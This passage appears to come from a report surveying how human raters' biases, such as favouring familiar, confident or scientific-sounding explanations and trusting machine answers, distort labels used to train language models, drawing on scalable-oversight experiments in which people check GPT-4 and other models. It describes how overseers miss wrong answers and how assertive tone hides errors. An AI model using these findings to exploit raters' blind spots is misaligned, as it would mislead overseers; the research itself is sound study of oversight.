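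The average ranks that people gave statements about Linda for probability and for resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. This is some evidence of substitution, but resemblance is often a fair guide to probability, so the two should agree on most statements anyway. The better evidence comes from "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller", the pair on which they must disagree. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller as less probable than the bank teller, so the sketch had caused the error by giving people something to compare.

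Tversky and Kahneman had allowed for a weaker effect than complete substitution. A person may try to judge correctness and still drift towards the impression of resemblance, as an estimate drifts towards a number the person has just heard. In the Bradley-Terry formula, complete substitution would remove the true qualities $r_A$ and $r_B$ and leave only the difference in resemblance. The weaker effect keeps the qualities and adds the bonus $b$ for resemblance. Experiments with real explanations support the weaker effect, since people rate good explanations higher than empty ones.

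### Ease of processing

An answer can also seem better because it is easy to take in, and earlier exposure makes things easier to take in. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed participants nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. Participants rated the items they had seen more often more favourably, although they had learned nothing more about them.

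Repetition affects belief as well as liking. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and students rated these as more likely to be true over time, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the truth effect. It may explain part of the appeal of the equal transit story, which many people have come across more than once.

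In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement, such as one that calls the Scottish kilt a sari, made it seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer when asked for it directly. Apparently people don't always consult what they know if a statement reads smoothly. A rater who could explain why the equal transit theory fails might therefore still give it some credit because it is familiar.

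Being easy to process doesn't always raise an explanation's ratings. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made a summary of neuroscience research more credible, and one proposed reason was that pictures are easy to process. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) lists four later papers that failed to find the effect, one of them with ten experiments and almost 2,000 participants. Its own experiment also found no benefit from adding brain images to a text about the brain.

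### Simple explanations and scientific-sounding ones

Tania Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, measured people's preference for simple explanations. She described aliens with two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two diseases each caused one. With no other information, people preferred the single disease.

Lombrozo then told participants how common the diseases were, so that the simpler explanation could be the less probable one. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000 and each of the others independently affects one in 20 (these numbers are invented). The probability that an alien has both common diseases is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400, which is 2.5 times the probability of the single disease. She found that people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured the more complex explanation, though they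 did favour it when the evidence for two diseases was unambiguous.

However, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that added an empty label for the thing being explained. A rater's idea of a good explanation probably depends on the kind of question. A diagnosis usually names one disease, while people may expect a scientific account to have several parts.

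The most thorough research on scientific-sounding explanations began with Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. They described 18 findings from psychology, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the circular one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't help explain why the effect occurs.

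Novices and students in a neuroscience class rated the circular explanations higher when they included neuroscience. Experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was added. But the added sentence also made the explanations longer, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues noticed that the neuroscience also interrupted the explanation and changed the structure of the sentence, which could have made the circularity harder to spot.

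They therefore moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end and tested 385 students in four experiments. The neuroscience still raised ratings, now for good explanations as well as circular ones. It raised them more than irrelevant information from the social sciences or from prestigious natural sciences did, so neither length nor prestige easily explains the result. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible. The researchers suggest that people regard the brain as the natural explanation for anything mental. If so, a sentence about the brain makes an answer look like the right kind of answer.

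*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about other people's knowledge. They rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). The circular versions scored close to zero either way. The effect reappeared among people with less expertise when the researchers put a larger set of findings to 430 people online. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

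The online results give a rough idea of the size of the bonus. Väth and colleagues fitted a model on a log-odds scale, like that of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, and good explanations scored 0.70 higher than circular ones. For people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, the published coefficients imply that irrelevant neuroscience also added about 0.70, so they would have found it hard to choose between a good explanation and a circular one with irrelevant neuroscience. It added about 1.01 for people without a diploma, who would have leaned towards the circular one, and about 0.39 for people with a general university degree. For neuroscientists at postdoctoral level or above, it lowered the score by about 0.53. These figures depend on the effect changing evenly from one level of expertise to the next, and they come from ratings of single explanations, not choices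 between two.

Väth and colleagues found no sign that adding neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones. Together with the 2015 result, this suggests that having the right features raises the rating of any answer. Such an effect would cancel out when people compare two answers written in the same style.

Even without decorative details, people rated good explanations only somewhat higher than circular ones, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and circular explanations, and a few experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

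### When the usual answer is a good guess

Relying on resemblance is often sensible, because the typical answer to a question is usually right. Suppose it is right for 90 questions out of 100, and a rater who checks the reasoning himself reaches the correct verdict on 75. He will be right more often if he always approves the typical answer than if he always follows his own check.

He can't get more than 90 right by combining his check with the usual answer. Among the 100 questions, his check will wrongly reject the usual answer in 22.5 cases on average (a quarter of 90) and rightly reject it in 7.5 (three quarters of 10). So when his check rejects the usual answer, that answer is still three times as likely to be right as wrong, and he should ignore the check.

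Approving the usual answer gives each rater the best score, but a developer who collects many ratings for each question would want raters to report their own checks. A majority vote corrects independent mistakes, but not the mistakes that raters all make by approving the usual answer. On the questions where that answer is wrong, the developer doesn't get the information they are paying for.

### Telling the two biases apart

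The equal transit story is widely believed and typical in form, so a high rating for it could come from either bias. An experimenter could separate the two biases by writing each explanation in a typical and an atypical form and asking the raters beforehand what they believe. The table shows the four versions for raters who believe the equal transit theory.

| | Usual form: a short textbook paragraph | Unusual form: steps that work back from the effect |
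|---|---|---|
| Believed: equal transit | The top of a wing is longer, so the air above moves faster to meet the air below. Faster air has lower pressure, and the wing rises. | The wing rises because the pressure above is lower. The pressure is lower because the air is faster. The air is faster because it must meet the air below. |
| Not believed: air turned downward | A wing turns the oncoming air downward. As the wing pushes the air down, the air pushes the wing up, and the wing rises. | The wing rises because the air pushes it up. The air pushes it up because the wing pushes the air down. The wing pushes the air down by turning it. |

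Prototype bias would raise ratings in the left column whichever theory the text gives, and confirmation bias would raise ratings in the top row whatever form the text takes. If form affects ratings only in the bottom row, raters are probably relying on form when they have no belief to judge the text by.

A difference between the rows could have causes other than belief, though. Raters may think the top row is better argued, or may have heard that theory more often. A second group of raters, who believe that wings turn air downward, would help separate these causes because their belief favours the other theory. Suppose the first group rates equal transit 1.0 point above the other theory, and the second group rates it 0.6 points below. If everything except belief affects both groups equally, belief accounts for half the difference between these figures, (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 points. The remaining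 0.2 points in favour of equal transit come from influences the groups share, such as having heard that theory often.

The groups may differ in more than belief, since people who hold the correct theory probably know more physics and can see what is wrong with the other theory. The experimenter could avoid this problem by inventing a topic, as Lombrozo did with her aliens, and randomly choosing which of two theories to teach each person.

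Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people recruited online read a newspaper article about an invented brain-scan study, which found either that the death penalty deters crime or that it doesn't. Supporters of the death penalty thought more highly of the study when it found a deterrent effect, and opponents when it found none. A second experiment, on abortion, produced the same pattern. Every article contained neuroscience, so these experiments show that belief affects how people rate a scientific-looking text, but not how much the scientific look added. Weisberg and colleagues varied the scientific look and the quality of the explanation, but not whether it agreed with readers' existing beliefs.

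## Experiments in which people check a model's answers

Psychologists wrote the explanations in most of the experiments described so far. Raters of a language model instead judge text that they usually know the model produced. This can add automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because it came from a machine. Researchers have studied people in this position mainly to learn how people can check systems more capable than they are, a problem called scalable oversight.

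### Checkers who already know the answer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. They did better than the model alone and better than people without the model. The researchers thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped participants.

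In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts and found little sign that questioning the model had helped. On MMLU, a set of questions that test factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8, according to the longer version of the paper.

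Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% right on any kind of question. By answering those 40 and copying the model on the other 60, the person scores 40 + 42 = 82. If the model gets 98% right, the same strategy scores 98.8, only 0.8 more than the model alone.

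The message counts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Bowman and colleagues also asked questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full. Participants could seldom know these answers beforehand, and the number of messages had no relation to accuracy. This fits the suggestion, but people with the model outscored the model alone on these questions too, which "answer if I know" can't explain.

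Knowing the answer can also make an explanation seem more useful than it is. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested explanations made of highlighted words. Small language models had searched short Wikipedia passages for answers to questions. Two methods, gradients and integrated gradients, estimated how much each word had affected a model's answer, and the researchers highlighted the ten words with the highest scores.

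In the first experiment by González and colleagues, 123 people read a question and a passage and predicted which words the model would pick as its answer, whether or not that answer was right. They saw the model's real choice after each question. Researchers often use this test to check whether an explanation helps people understand a model. But if the model is usually right, participants can do well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the highlights that serve as the explanation. The team calls this belief bias, using the term more broadly than research on syllogisms does.

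To control for this, the researchers added a bad model trained to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage. They also added distractor sentences, which mislead models but not people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer.

| Model and passage | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passage | 45% | 79% | 84% |
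| Good model, distractor added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model, ordinary passage | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, distractor added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

The first row shows the usual test, in which integrated gradients does best. With the bad model, the order reverses. On ordinary passages, people who saw the bad model without highlights gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. They kept answering the question themselves even though they could see each time that the model had answered differently.

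The second experiment asked 48 people to compare the highlights from two models side by side and choose the model that would perform better in general. When one was the bad model, people chose correctly 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, which is not a significant difference. The researchers then replaced the bad model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the good model. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. Half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

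Someone who had run only the usual tests would therefore have recommended integrated gradients, whereas the controls favour the other method. But the controls changed more than belief, because the bad model follows a single rule that highlights may reveal. González and colleagues also point out that engineers might make better use of integrated gradients than crowd workers did. Still, people's success doesn't show that they used the explanation if they can answer the question without it.

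### Questions beyond the checker's knowledge

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that participants could hardly answer alone. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (mostly surgery) and Lojban, an invented language that very few people know.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, one from each subject. They gave a first guess, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again, without looking anything up. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. The longer version of the paper names GPT-4 when it introduces this experiment, but its methods section and the published paper both name GPT-3.5.

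The first guesses were right 55% of the time. After chatting with the model, people were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Another group, which got extra help described below, reached 73%.

Participants lost more correct answers by overruling the model than they gained. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. Since overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have failed to accept a correct answer about 100 times. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the correct answer. Another 12 successes resulted from slips, luck, prior knowledge or an outside source. In the other 40, about a fifth of the 192, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's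 replies or had worked out the answer from information in them. Looking for contradictions does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

The main experiment gave people more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Participants gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research, in which they weren't allowed to use AI chatbots.

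A random half also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had generated to help people check its answer. In one problem, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The first suggestion in the guidance was to look up the exact meaning of the word that GPT-4 had translated as "cry".

People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, not a significant difference. Neither group did better than they would have by accepting GPT-4's answers. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the guidance did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The guidance made no difference among the remaining 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer and had slightly different instructions.

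Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. For the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Surgery had the highest share of useful suggestions (10 out of 18), and Lojban had the lowest (4 out of 18).

The most important result is that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. The bonus didn't prevent this. Their confidence rose by 0.72 less on the log-odds scale when the answer was wrong, a factor of about two in the odds, so they evidently learned something from their research, but not enough to turn them against a wrong answer. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the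 correct answer."

The scores of the people without guidance were also unusually close together, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, or two questions. If each person had had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. The smaller spread means that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were all following GPT-4, and a majority vote can't correct errors that they share.

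Another ten people did the research without seeing any of GPT-4's answers. Their average was also 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may help the weakest checkers and hold back the strongest. However, Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately, and ten people are too few to be sure.

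### Arguments for both answers

The group that reached 73% in the preliminary experiment read two arguments by GPT-3.5 before the conversation, one for each answer. This possible remedy for confirmation bias is a version of "consider the opposite" in which the model, rather than the participant, comes up with the opposing case.

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the planned comparison. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than people who hadn't. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, by an average of 1.07 on the log-odds scale compared with 1.60. For someone who starts with 50% confidence in the model's answer, these shifts would raise it to about 74% and 83%. The first is closer to the model's actual accuracy of 75%.

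However, participants who were given the two arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, on a measure that rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model being right three times out of four, so people who trusted it confidently usually scored well.

The benefit on wrong answers is promising but uncertain, because the researchers had not planned this analysis and each participant faced only one such question. Recchia and colleagues cite a similar result by Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges. Arguments for both sides made those judges more accurate when the model under review was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss among people. Their main experiment tested research guidance instead of opposing arguments, so they haven't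 shown that opposing arguments help with a stronger model such as GPT-4. A stronger model's argument for the wrong answer may also be more convincing.

### Confirmation bias, automation bias or misleading evidence

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. On their account, people who see GPT-4's answer come to believe it, and then count anything that supports part of the answer as support for the whole. Confidence may instead have risen because people trusted the answer as coming from an AI system, or because the evidence they found was misleading enough to persuade a careful reader.

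The first rise, straight after people read GPT-4's answer, doesn't help to decide. Anyone who knows that a source is usually right should move towards what it says. The second rise, during the research, is more informative because there is a limit to what good reasoning can produce. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model's answer is right and $E$ the evidence a reader finds. A reader who weighs evidence correctly adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to his log odds. If the model is wrong, the average of that change is

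$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \;\middle|\; \neg H\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(E \mid \neg H)\,\|\,P(E \mid H)\big) \le 0.$$

The right-hand side can't be positive, because $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative. Across many questions that the model gets wrong, such a reader's average confidence in the model's answer, measured in log-odds, should therefore fall or stay the same.

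Searching for support could raise a reader's confidence in a model's answer even when the answer is wrong. In an invented example, a search finds some support 90% of the time when the answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Finding support should then multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and finding none should multiply them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. When the answer is wrong, the log odds should change by an average of 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31 per search. If the reader weighs support correctly but ignores the searches that find none, his log odds instead rise by an average of 0.24 when the answer is wrong and 0.36 when it is right.

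That is the pattern in the experiment, where confidence rose whether GPT-4 was right or wrong, but rose less when it was wrong. It also fits the comments of several participants, who wrote that they had found nothing against the model's answer and had taken this as a reason to believe it. If they mainly looked up the claims in GPT-4's reasoning, they were using the positive test strategy, and many of the claims in a wrong answer can be true.

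The calculation shows that people misjudged their evidence, but it doesn't show that bias was the cause. There were only 12 wrong answers, and a non-expert cannot know how often web pages seem to support a wrong answer about surgery. Someone who looks up the equal transit theory will find many pages that repeat it, and can become more confident in it without favouring it. Trust in the AI clearly influenced some people too. One participant admitted that they barely understood a legal question and sided with the AI because it is usually right.

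A small interview study offers some evidence that people favour explanations they agree with, even when they think a person wrote them. In *Just Like Me*, Ferguson, Aoyagui and colleagues (2024) showed 20 people eight short explanations of why something was or wasn't sexist. GPT-3 had written four and people the other four, but participants weren't told which. Nobody asked for their own views, yet 19 of the 20 compared an explanation with their own opinion, and they found explanations that matched it more convincing and trustworthy. One said that disagreeing with an explanation made it hard to rate at all. Participants made these comparisons mostly when they thought a person had written the text, so automation bias is unlikely to be the cause. However, the questions were matters of opinion, so there were no correct answers to measure mistakes against, and the finding comes from what people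 said in interviews, not from a comparison of ratings.

Recchia and colleagues' experiment most needs a randomly assigned control group that researches the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. The researchers would track this group's confidence in GPT-4's answers. If it also rose on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the evidence online would be misleading; otherwise, the cause would be seeing the answer first. The ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers come close to this control, but Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random and report only their overall accuracy.

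A second control would separate the two biases. Another group would see the same answers and reasoning but believe they came from a person who is right as often as the model. The table shows, for each bias, whether confidence in wrong answers should still rise during research if that bias is the cause.

| Explanation | Answer not shown | Answer credited to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | No | Yes, about as much |
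| Automation bias | No | Less, or not at all |
| Misleading evidence | Yes | Yes, about as much |

A further test could use the participants' screen recordings to show new readers the pages that a participant found, but not GPT-4's answer. If the new readers are not persuaded of the wrong answer, the participant probably misread the evidence. If they are persuaded, the pages themselves leaned towards that answer, perhaps because the participant had searched for support for it.

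*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to the first control and uses a newer model. Crowd workers checked the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web for each sentence and produced quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a measure of its confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 88% of the time and people working alone 75%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right 60% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71%.

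Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the assistant's output. People who saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on it too much. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped people on sentences where the assistant was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. Accuracy on the full set rose to 91% when the researchers used this group's verdicts for the 280 sentences and the assistant's for the rest.

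The evidence alone did no harm, so misleading evidence is a less likely explanation, at least for fact-checking. The result doesn't distinguish confirmation bias from automation bias, because hiding the verdict removes both the machine's authority and the belief that people might then try to confirm. As people got better at the task, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the forms of help that included a verdict made them less accurate.

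These crowd workers weren't specialists, and neither were most of Recchia and colleagues' participants. Of the 116 people in their main experiment, including the ten who worked without GPT-4, 16 had professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Experience made no significant difference to the probability people gave the correct answer, but with so few experienced people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Recchia and colleagues expect that the bias may be weaker in experts, who find it easier to judge whether an answer is right.

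## How the two biases enter labelled data

A rater's mistake affects a model only if it ends up in the training data, as a written explanation, a label, a score or a choice between two answers.

### Written explanations

Developers can use raters' written explanations of their labels to train models to explain their own answers, or as a standard for judging models' explanations. Both uses assume that the rater knew why the label was right.

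Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, doubts that people always do. The paper divides these explanations into three types:

- **Proximal mechanism** tells how the text leads to the label. Asked whether an album came out in 1997, someone might explain that "it" in the second sentence means the album and that "on July 1, 1997" gives the date of its release.
- **Evidence** consists of the words or sentences that support the label. It doesn't say how they support it, so Tan doesn't count it as an explanation in the full sense.
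- **Procedure** is a rule that anyone could follow, such as checking whether the words "and his wife" stand between two people's names.

Tan argues that people can give valid explanations when a question requires only logical inference from a text, as with the album, although they leave out many steps. They have more trouble when they know that something is so but not why. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail what makes it start. People are also poor at reporting how they reached a judgement. Tan cites research on admission decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

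Annotators write an explanation even when they don't know the reason. An annotator for one dataset was given a caption describing several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and had to explain why it follows that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. The label is right because the caption says the bikers are on a stone road, and the spectators are irrelevant to it.

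When people know the right label but not the reason for it, either bias could lead them to a wrong explanation. For example, someone who has to explain why wings produce lift may write down the equal transit story, and checking the labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because wings do produce lift. But Tan's argument is based on earlier psychology and a few examples, not on a count of faulty explanations, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

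### Labels suggested by a machine

To save time, developers may have a model fill in the labels and pay people to correct them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year, "according to the AI", and the person had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

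The researchers varied three things at random. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to reject it. Half of all participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

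Participants judged about two-thirds of these seven figures correctly. They would have scored 43% by accepting every figure and 57% by rejecting every one. How many errors they caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, for example with two digits swapped | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
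| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. A figure that breaks a rule, for instance by covering only part of the company, can still look exactly like the correct answer, which may be why people accepted it. But everyone did the task with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many people would have picked the same wrong figure without one.

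The bonus made no meaningful difference, and neither did the first three figures. Having to enter a correct value made people reject fewer figures, both right and wrong. Their accuracy was slightly higher as a result (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject a figure, without changing how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones.

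Attitudes to AI mattered more. The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Most of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting more of them improved accuracy, but it might not with a model that is usually right. The result is evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show whether people also favoured figures that matched their beliefs about a company, because Beck and colleagues didn't ask about those beliefs.

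### Overall quality scores

When raters give a single score for quality, they must decide how much accuracy should count. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much weight raters give it. One group of crowd workers scored outputs from several 2023 language models from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. In a statistical model of the scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score by 0.95 points and a factual error by only about 0.35.

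The researchers then secretly instructed the models to write in different tones, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, whatever the answer's tone. The shortfall was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers in the model's normal tone and 22 for assertive ones. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normal ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

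This is good evidence that an assertive tone hides errors, with two reservations. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, who had predicted the result. The models also wrote new answers for each tone, so the answers differed in content too. The cautious ones tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this could be because raters reward confidence or because better answers sound more confident. In a tentative comparison, the paper also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with similar quality scores. The two models differ in other ways, so the training method may not be the cause.

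Trust in a confident tone is a form of prototype bias if raters trust the tone because correct answers usually have it. The equal transit story about lift benefits from this trust, since people usually tell it without hedging. An honest account that mentions what the simple version leaves out may sound less certain.

Some later work tests other surface features, often with language models as the judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people and models compared 30 pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people preferred markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which is too close to half to show a preference. Four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, so on this small sample, replacing human raters with models would strengthen a preference for form. *Toward Robust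 LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests assertiveness, among other features, by altering one irrelevant feature of an answer while trying to keep its quality the same. That design avoids the changes in content that complicate the earlier result, but it tests only models.

### Choices without a preference

A rater who has no opinion on two answers must still choose one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many give a different answer when asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the ratings used to train models are also given without a real opinion.

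They distinguish four things that a rating can record. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone with no view at all. A "constructed preference" is a view the person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A "measurement artifact" comes from misreading the task or the scale. The fourth is a genuine preference, which is what the usual training method assumes a rating records.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score models' replies, the researchers found 44 cases where someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a model's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed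 balanced the first time and evasive the second.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the same person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons, but the comparisons covered only three pairs of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a subject such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's separate simulation of five-rater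 panels, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half instead of from all the raters, and for 11 when they came only from the other half.

These changes show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new labels are better, because nobody knows the correct verdicts. The measure is also questionable because it counts raters as inconsistent if they give different scores to a mild prompt and a serious one on the same subject, which a careful rater should do.

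Constructed preference is the most useful category for the two biases. A rater with no opinion about wings constructs a preference when he picks the explanation that resembles the usual one. Asking him again might reveal this, if something else came to mind the second time. Repeating the question wouldn't expose a rater who firmly believes the equal transit story, because he would choose it every time and appear to have a genuine preference.

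Working conditions might also influence raters' choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress makes raters favour comforting answers, but they present only a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, without data from raters.

### Why more raters don't help

Developers often collect several ratings of each item and keep the majority verdict. If each of $n$ raters is independently wrong with probability $q$, and $n$ is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

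$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

In the invented example of the choice formula, a shared preference for the familiar explanation made each rater wrong 62% of the time. The table compares this error rate with one of 40% and shows how often two separate panels of the same size would reach the same verdict. A developer without the correct answers can observe only this agreement between panels.

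| Raters per panel | Majority wrong, if each is wrong 62% of the time | Two panels agree | Majority wrong, if each is wrong 40% of the time | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 53% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 72% | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 89% | 81% | 15% | 74% |

Larger panels make the biased labels worse and the other labels better, but agreement rises in both cases. Agreement is higher for the biased labels, so a developer who judged label quality by agreement would trust the worse labels more.

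A real dataset mixes the two cases. Suppose raters are wrong 20% of the time on 90 ordinary questions and 62% of the time on ten questions that invite a common misconception. A single rater gets about 24 of the 100 wrong. Panels of 25 get about nine wrong, nearly all of them among the ten misconceptions. The panels' labels are much better overall, but a model trained on them would be trained on data that marks the popular mistake as correct more consistently than a single rater's labels do.

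Agreement between annotators can also be a poor guide to label quality in practice. Hosking and colleagues found what they call good agreement between crowd workers on factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect), yet the crowd workers in their second experiment missed many of the errors that the researchers found. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate the quality of labels when every annotator has seen the same suggestion from a machine.

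The way researchers calculate agreement can also make it look stronger than it is. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines superficial features that reward models favour, reports agreement of 72% to 86% among three people, depending on the feature. A unanimous vote counts as 100% and a vote of two to one as 67%. If three people chose between two answers by tossing coins, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and their agreement would average 75%, so the lower figures are not evidence of shared judgement.

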